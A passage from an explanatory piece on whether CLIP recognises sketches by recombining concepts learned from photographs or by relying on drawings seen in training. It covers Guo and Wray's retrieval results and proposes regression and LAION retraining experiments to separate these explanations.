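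Guo and Wray also showed that a model can improve at retrieval without improving at recombination. They added a small correction to the model's scores, based on how often each word and pair had appeared in training. When the model searched for descriptions of a video, its average score rose from 32.9 to 33.7. The gain came from familiar pairs, while the score for new pairs fell from 26.1 to 24.5. The correction also made the model no better at distinguishing "cut onion" from "wash onion" or "cut tomato".

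These results cover only one model and actions in video, so they provide little direct evidence about sketches. But they show why a high average score is weak evidence that a model can recombine concepts. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch may likewise be an average over many familiar pairings, such as sketched guitars, and a few new ones.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Variety of style, recombination and concept frequency can all contribute at once. CLIP may need many pictures of guitars to learn what a guitar is, and drawings in several styles to learn features that photographs and drawings share. It could then recognise a drawn guitar after seeing few drawn guitars, or none. How much each factor contributes in LAION remains an open question.

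A first estimate would need no new training. Researchers could count the photographs (p) and renditions (r) of each ImageNet class that stayed in the sketch-pruned data, then fit the pruned model's accuracy on sketches of that class:

accuracy ≈ α + β₁ · log(1 + p) + β₂ · log(1 + r).

This resembles the regression by Guo and Wray. If β₂ is large, CLIP probably relies on drawings of the same object. If β₂ is close to zero and β₁ is large, recombination becomes a more likely explanation. The estimate would not be conclusive, because people may mostly draw objects that are easy to recognise in a drawing.

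Retraining CLIP would give a stronger test. Researchers could delete every rendition of 500 ImageNet classes from LAION, keep the photographs, train a model on what remains, and compare it with one trained after removing the same number of renditions of other objects. If accuracy on sketches of the 500 classes held up, CLIP would have to be combining what it learned from photographs of those classes with what it learned from sketches of other objects. Testing the model with all 1,000 class names and then with only those 500 would also reveal the shortcut, because the shorter list leaves out the classes whose sketches stayed in training.

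To measure the effect of variety, researchers would have to change the number of styles while keeping the number of renditions and the objects they show fixed. To measure the effect of frequency, they could remove some of the photographs of certain classes and keep all the renditions. Kempf and colleagues propose starting such experiments from the photograph-only part of LAION-200M, to which researchers could add chosen styles and classes. Nobody seems to have done this as of December 2026.
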